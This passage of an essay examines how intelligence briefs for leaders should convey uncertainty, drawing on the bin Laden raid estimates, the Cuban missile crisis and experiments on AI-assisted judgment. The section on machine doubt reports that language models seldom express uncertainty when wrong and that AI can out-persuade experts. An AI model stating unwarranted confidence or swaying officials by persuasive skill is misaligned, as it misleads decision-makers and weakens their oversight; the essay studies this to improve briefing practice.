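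Invented figures can show how much the missing doubt mattered. Suppose that boarding the ship gains 50 units if it carries the components and loses 40 if it doesn't. Rereading the original intelligence takes a few hours and settles the question, but carries a 5% risk that the ship gets away. If *p* is the probability that the components are on board, boarding at once is worth 50*p* − 40(1 − *p*), or 90*p* − 40. Checking first is worth 0.95 × 50*p*, or 47.5*p*. Boarding at once is better only if *p* is above about 94%. At 60%, it is worth 14 and checking first is worth 28.5. Readers of a report that states the cargo as fact would take *p* to be 100%, so checking would look like a waste of time.

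The officials who stopped the operation could check the intelligence about the manifest. If the report's claim had instead been that Beijing wanted a confrontation, they would have had no comparable record to check, and the mistake might have lasted longer.

Sources told CNN that similar errors had happened before. The Maritime Executive reports that the American services have no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when identifying and selecting targets. The services also have few people to write such guidelines. In *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, Oliverio (2026) reports that the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

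### Seven numbers about one house

President Obama had the opposite problem in the spring of 2011, when he was told about the doubt in a form he found useless. Analysts were debating whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. This too was a question of fact, and the evidence was also consistent with the occupant being another terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, the question came up in roughly 40 intelligence reviews and several meetings with the president.

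At a meeting in March, the leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance that he was in the Abbottabad compound as high as 95%. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director of intelligence, put it at 60%. Most people said about 80%, and some went as low as 40% or 30%. By several accounts, this left Obama more confused than before, and he objected to "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". He concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty. He ordered the raid on 29 April, and the troops found bin Laden in the compound.

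In a radio interview published by WUSF (2014), Friedman said that by settling on fifty-fifty, Obama had implicitly given the most weight to the lowest estimates, which were the least credible. The arithmetic supports the point about weight, since combining the common estimate of 80% with the lowest one of 30% gives 50% only if the lowest gets 60% of the weight (0.6 × 30% plus 0.4 × 80%). Friedman would have given the president a weighted average of everyone's views and a separate statement of confidence.

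It is harder to say whether the low estimates were less credible. According to Mark Bowden's history of the operation, *The Finish*, Morell told the president that the advisers all had the same intelligence and differed mainly because of their past experience. Morell had lived through the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons. Friedman's own later survey found national security officials badly overconfident, and a president who suspected this in 2011 would have had good reason to discount an estimate of 80% or 95%.

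In *The Point Of Probabilities*, the economist John Kay argues that Obama was not estimating anything. Kay thinks Obama's complaint about disguised uncertainty makes this clear, and that Obama accepted he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was in the compound. If Kay is right, a better average would not have satisfied Obama.

On either interpretation, the advisers spent the meeting on the wrong question. Obama was willing to order the raid at even odds, so an adviser who said 60% and one who said 95% were giving him the same advice. Only the estimates of 30% and 40% could have changed his decision. An aide could have asked the president what odds he needed, then asked the few advisers with lower estimates to explain them.

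Friedman and Zeckhauser would also include the estimate's *responsiveness*, their term for how far it might move if the president waited for more information. For example, a brief might say that the chance is about 70% and that another month of surveillance is unlikely to move it by more than ten points. That would be more useful to a president deciding whether to wait than seven people's opinions.

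### Numbers and words

Many officials fear that a figure such as 70% will look more scientific than it is, and that leaders will then take bigger risks and stop looking for information. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this in survey experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people recruited online. Participants judged proposed actions, with probabilities given in either numbers or words.

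Contrary to that fear, people who saw numbers were less willing to support the actions and more willing to gather further information. One likely reason is that a vague phrase lets readers supply whatever odds they hope for, as Kennedy did before the Bay of Pigs. Friedman and colleagues note that in 2009 General Stanley McChrystal told Obama that sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan offered "the best prospect for success", which could still be a poor prospect.

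The second, less welcome result is that using numbers made participants more overconfident when they had to estimate probabilities themselves, especially those who were worst at the task. This suggests that a leader should read numbers from people with a record of good estimates but be wary of asking everyone in the room for one, which is roughly how Obama got his 95%.

A statement of confidence can also mislead readers who don't know what it refers to. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, distinguish the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and the responsiveness of the estimate to new information. In their experiments, national security professionals reacted differently to each. "Low confidence" could mean any of these, so a brief should specify which. A leader can wait if new information is coming, but gains nothing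 by waiting if the experts have disagreed for years.

### Sources that contradict each other

In a 1999 study by the psychologist Michael Smithson, participants generally preferred sources that agreed on something vague to sources that contradicted each other. They also found the contradictory sources less credible. In an intelligence brief, two analysts might both say that the chance of an attack is somewhere between 20% and 60%, or one might say 20% and the other 60%. A reader who trusts them equally learns about as much either way.

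The preference was strong when the possible outcome was good, but participants split almost evenly when it was bad. Crises are mostly about bad outcomes, so leaders may mind conflicting advice less than the main result suggests. But the loss of credibility appeared whether the outcome was good or bad. In a 2011 study by Laure Cabantous and colleagues, American insurers charged more for flood and hurricane cover, but less for house fire cover, when experts contradicted each other than when the experts agreed on a range.

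These results are a problem for proposals to have separate advocates argue each reading. Two advocates who contradict each other may both lose credibility, even if together they describe the evidence accurately. A side-by-side table has one author, who can write that the evidence fits two explanations. This is closer to the agreed range that people find easier to accept. However, none of the experiments concerned an opponent's motives, and if the single author has smoothed over a real dispute, the table will reassure the leader but mislead them.

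### When the doubt comes from a machine

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants made a choice, saw advice from a human or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust the machine slightly. Those with a little more knowledge were the most likely to defer to it too readily, a tendency that leveled off among people who knew a lot. Participants were also more influenced by a machine that the researchers had described as highly competent.

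If the pattern holds for officials, teaching them the basics of AI will not be enough. A short course could move a skeptical minister into the group that trusts the software too much. However, the participants were members of the public and faced no real consequences.

How an AI words its doubt also matters. In a 2024 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues at Princeton and Microsoft, 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with words like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but", which intelligence reports nearly always use, had a weaker effect that could be due to chance.

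Models may not volunteer doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found that the models of the time rarely expressed uncertainty, even when they were wrong. When the models were asked to express it, an average of 47% of the answers they marked as confident were wrong. Newer models are better calibrated, but the study also found that the people whose ratings shape models' training preferred answers without expressions of uncertainty, a cause that could persist.

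A longer explanation can have the same effect as confident wording. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people trusted a model's answer more when its explanation was longer, although the longer explanations were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to match the model's own confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

A model can also sway leaders just by being persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Officials who have classified evidence and are suspicious by profession may be harder to persuade than the study's participants. Still, if a staff gives each reading an AI advocate,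 a president could be convinced by the skill of whichever one spoke longest. It helps to give the advocates equal word limits and to keep any one of them from talking with the president alone.

### What British officials did with AI-based intelligence

The closest thing to a test with real leaders is a study that the British intelligence community requested from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) interviewed or held focus groups with 30 analysts and officials. They then had 16 senior officials make high-stakes decisions in an exercise about election security, using the invented output of a plausible AI system.

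The officials were far more demanding than commanders seem to have been in the case of the Chinese ship. They questioned the AI-based findings much harder than they usually question other intelligence, and all of them were uncomfortable with a model whose workings nobody could explain. They asked for supporting evidence that humans could read. They considered the AI's output a good reason to investigate but not a sufficient reason to act.

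The officials also trusted AI more to identify that something had happened than to explain why. Their view resembles CSET's proposal to keep machines away from judgments of intent, though they weren't following a rule. This is evidence about their trust in AI, not about its accuracy, so they could be wrong to make the distinction.

Unlike in the American case, the British officials knew AI was involved. They also knew researchers were watching, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that this may have changed the officials' behavior. The exercise took place in January 2024, when fewer officials used AI every day. Hughes and colleagues expected the demand for reassurance to fall as officials grew used to AI, so it is unclear how much of this caution remains.

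Scrutinizing the model also left some participants out of parts of the conversation. A few who wanted technical details, such as how developers had trained and tested the model, came to lead the discussion. One official admitted to knowing very little about AI and not feeling "confident enough to make a decision". This fits Horowitz and Kahn's finding that the least experienced people tend to distrust AI. Technical questions about the software can also determine who gets heard on the policy.

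Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend a layered brief. The top layer is an assessment that anyone can understand, with technical annexes available on request. Optional short expert briefings would come just before an important meeting. Analysts would reduce a model's many error rates to two measures, accuracy and past consistency, and then to one rating, which would help them choose a word on the official likelihood scale.

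This suits busy readers. One interviewee thought that "if a report requires any skill and interpretation" from its reader, something has gone wrong. But each reduction discards information. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on familiar cases and 50% of the time on unfamiliar ones, and nine in ten of its test cases were familiar. Its overall accuracy is about 90%. A leader facing an unfamiliar crisis would see that figure in the top layer unless an analyst had replaced it, and the annex would help only if the leader asked for it.

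Hughes and colleagues also found general agreement that most finished assessments need only disclose that AI was used, since the analyst is responsible for the result. One interviewee warned that details about a tool might lead readers to give it too much weight. The case of the Chinese ship is a strong reason to disclose a little more when a conclusion depends on the AI. A commander who reads that "a chatbot identified the cargo" knows what to verify, but "AI assisted with this report" could refer to a spelling check.

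### One more voice in the room

In Chivvis and Kavanagh's workshop on a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, the experts who stopped to question the hypothetical AI assistant did what the British officials did. Chivvis and Kavanagh had expected AI to save time, but the assistant became "just another voice in the process", and the group had to develop confidence in it. Such systems also give people more material to weigh and authenticate, so they can create as many questions as they resolve.

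Chivvis and Kavanagh write that the delay could make the United States lose the initiative and leave it reacting to its opponent. But an assistant that suggests overlooked options might also keep a group from fixating on whatever it heard first or most recently. If the group trusted the assistant too much, everyone would instead converge on whatever it suggested. They think prior experience with the system could determine which of these happens.

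They also point out that the departments with the most money will probably build the best systems, and in Washington that means the Defense Department. Its reading of an opponent could then carry extra weight because its software was better. In 1972, Alexander George worried about the same inequality among human advocates. The workshop was one discussion with no comparison group, so it can suggest such problems but can't show how common they are.

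### Paralysis and convenient readings

Critics of briefs that show doubt fear that leaders will fail to act. The experiments with numbers give this some support, since people who saw probabilities wanted more information before acting. Whether that is a fault depends on the harm a delay could do. Waiting a few hours made sense with the Chinese ship, but in a surprise attack those hours could be the only warning a country gets.

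The historical cases give less reason to worry about paralysis than the theory does. Obama complained of confusion but still ordered a dangerous raid within weeks. On 27 October 1962, Kennedy and his advisers could not agree on why Khrushchev had changed his terms, but by evening they had sent a reply that made sense under most of their explanations. Both presidents had an option that did not depend on settling the argument. Paralysis is more likely when every available action is disastrous under one of the readings. Leaving this out of the brief would make the leader more decisive without reducing the danger.

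The other danger is that a leader offered several readings will take the one that suits existing policy. In a study of 954 Danish politicians, Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) found that the politicians tended to misinterpret evidence when it conflicted with their prior attitudes. Baekgaard's team had expected more evidence to correct this, but it strengthened the influence of those attitudes.

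A single estimate gives a leader fewer readings to choose from, but the leader can still reject it or ask another agency for one they prefer. The Israeli government received a clear warning about Hamas in September 2023 and kept its own view. A list of readings at least leaves a record that the leader was given the alternative. The brief can make it harder to choose a reading for convenience by giving probabilities that add up to 100% and stating what would be lost if each reading were wrongly dismissed. The fixed total also helps prevent the brief from making every scenario sound likely.

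### Order, length, a default and a trigger

*Order* mainly affects anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one hears. Hughes and colleagues give the example of an AI report of an imminent attack that continues to alarm leaders after human analysts have judged the risk to be lower. The simplest remedy is for people to record their own view before they see the machine's. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this in 2022 with veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with help from AI. Those who had to commit to a reading before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Committing first therefore suits questions on which the model has no proven advantage, such as motives, but could worsen results where the model's record is better than the staff's.

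The length of a brief affects both overconfidence and the choice of convenient readings. The brief should be short, and each reading should get the same space because people take a longer explanation for a better one. But staffs can also strip the doubt from a short brief more easily. They copy sentences from one document to the next and leave the footnotes and annexes behind, so doubt is more likely to survive if it is in the same sentence as the claim.

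| Sentence in the first report | What a hurried reader is likely to pass on |
|---|---|
| "The ship is carrying components for nuclear weapons (AI-assisted analysis, see annex)." | "The ship is carrying components for nuclear weapons." |
| "A chatbot's reading of the manifest, which nobody has checked, is that the ship is carrying components for nuclear weapons." | "A chatbot thinks the ship is carrying components for nuclear weapons." |

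With *a stated default*, the staff know what to assume and do if the leader makes no decision, so doubt does not stop their work. The default should be whatever does the least harm if it proves wrong, which may not follow from the most probable reading. Kennedy's committee set a default on 23 October, agreeing that if the Soviets shot down a U-2, American aircraft would attack the missile site responsible. This would have answered a deliberate Soviet challenge quickly and clearly. But when a U-2 was shot down four days later, nobody knew whose decision it was, and Kennedy put the plan aside. If a default requires an irreversible act, someone must be able to cancel it in time.

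*A trigger for revision* is a stated event or time at which the staff will reconsider the question. It limits paralysis, because the wait has a defined end, and makes a convenient reading harder to hold on to after the evidence has changed. The staff can work out the triggers in advance.

The version of the 1962 matrix that allowed for either an order from Moscow or a decision by officers in Cuba in the U-2 case gave about 32% for "bargaining", 48% for "overruled" and 20% for "stalling". Using Bayes' rule to combine those figures with the earlier predictions for Monday evening gives the following results.

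| What happens by Monday evening | Bargaining | Overruled | Stalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khrushchev makes a new concession in his own name | 63% | 24% | 13% |
| He makes no new concession | 18% | 59% | 23% |
| Soviet forces shoot down another plane | 13% | 76% | 12% |

Each row uses one event by itself, and the last adds up to 101% because of rounding. The first event would reverse the ranking, so it is the one to watch most closely. A cover note for that evening could put the default and the triggers together in a few lines:

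> We do not know who ordered the attack on the U-2, and no order tonight should depend on a guess about it. Unless the president directs otherwise, our aircraft will not attack the missile sites before Monday evening, and we will answer Khrushchev's first letter. We chose this course because we can still attack on Tuesday but cannot undo an attack on Sunday. It does not depend on Khrushchev being in control, which we put at about one chance in three. The drawback is that more missiles may be ready by Tuesday. We will reconsider at once if he makes a new concession or if we lose another plane, and on Monday evening in any case.
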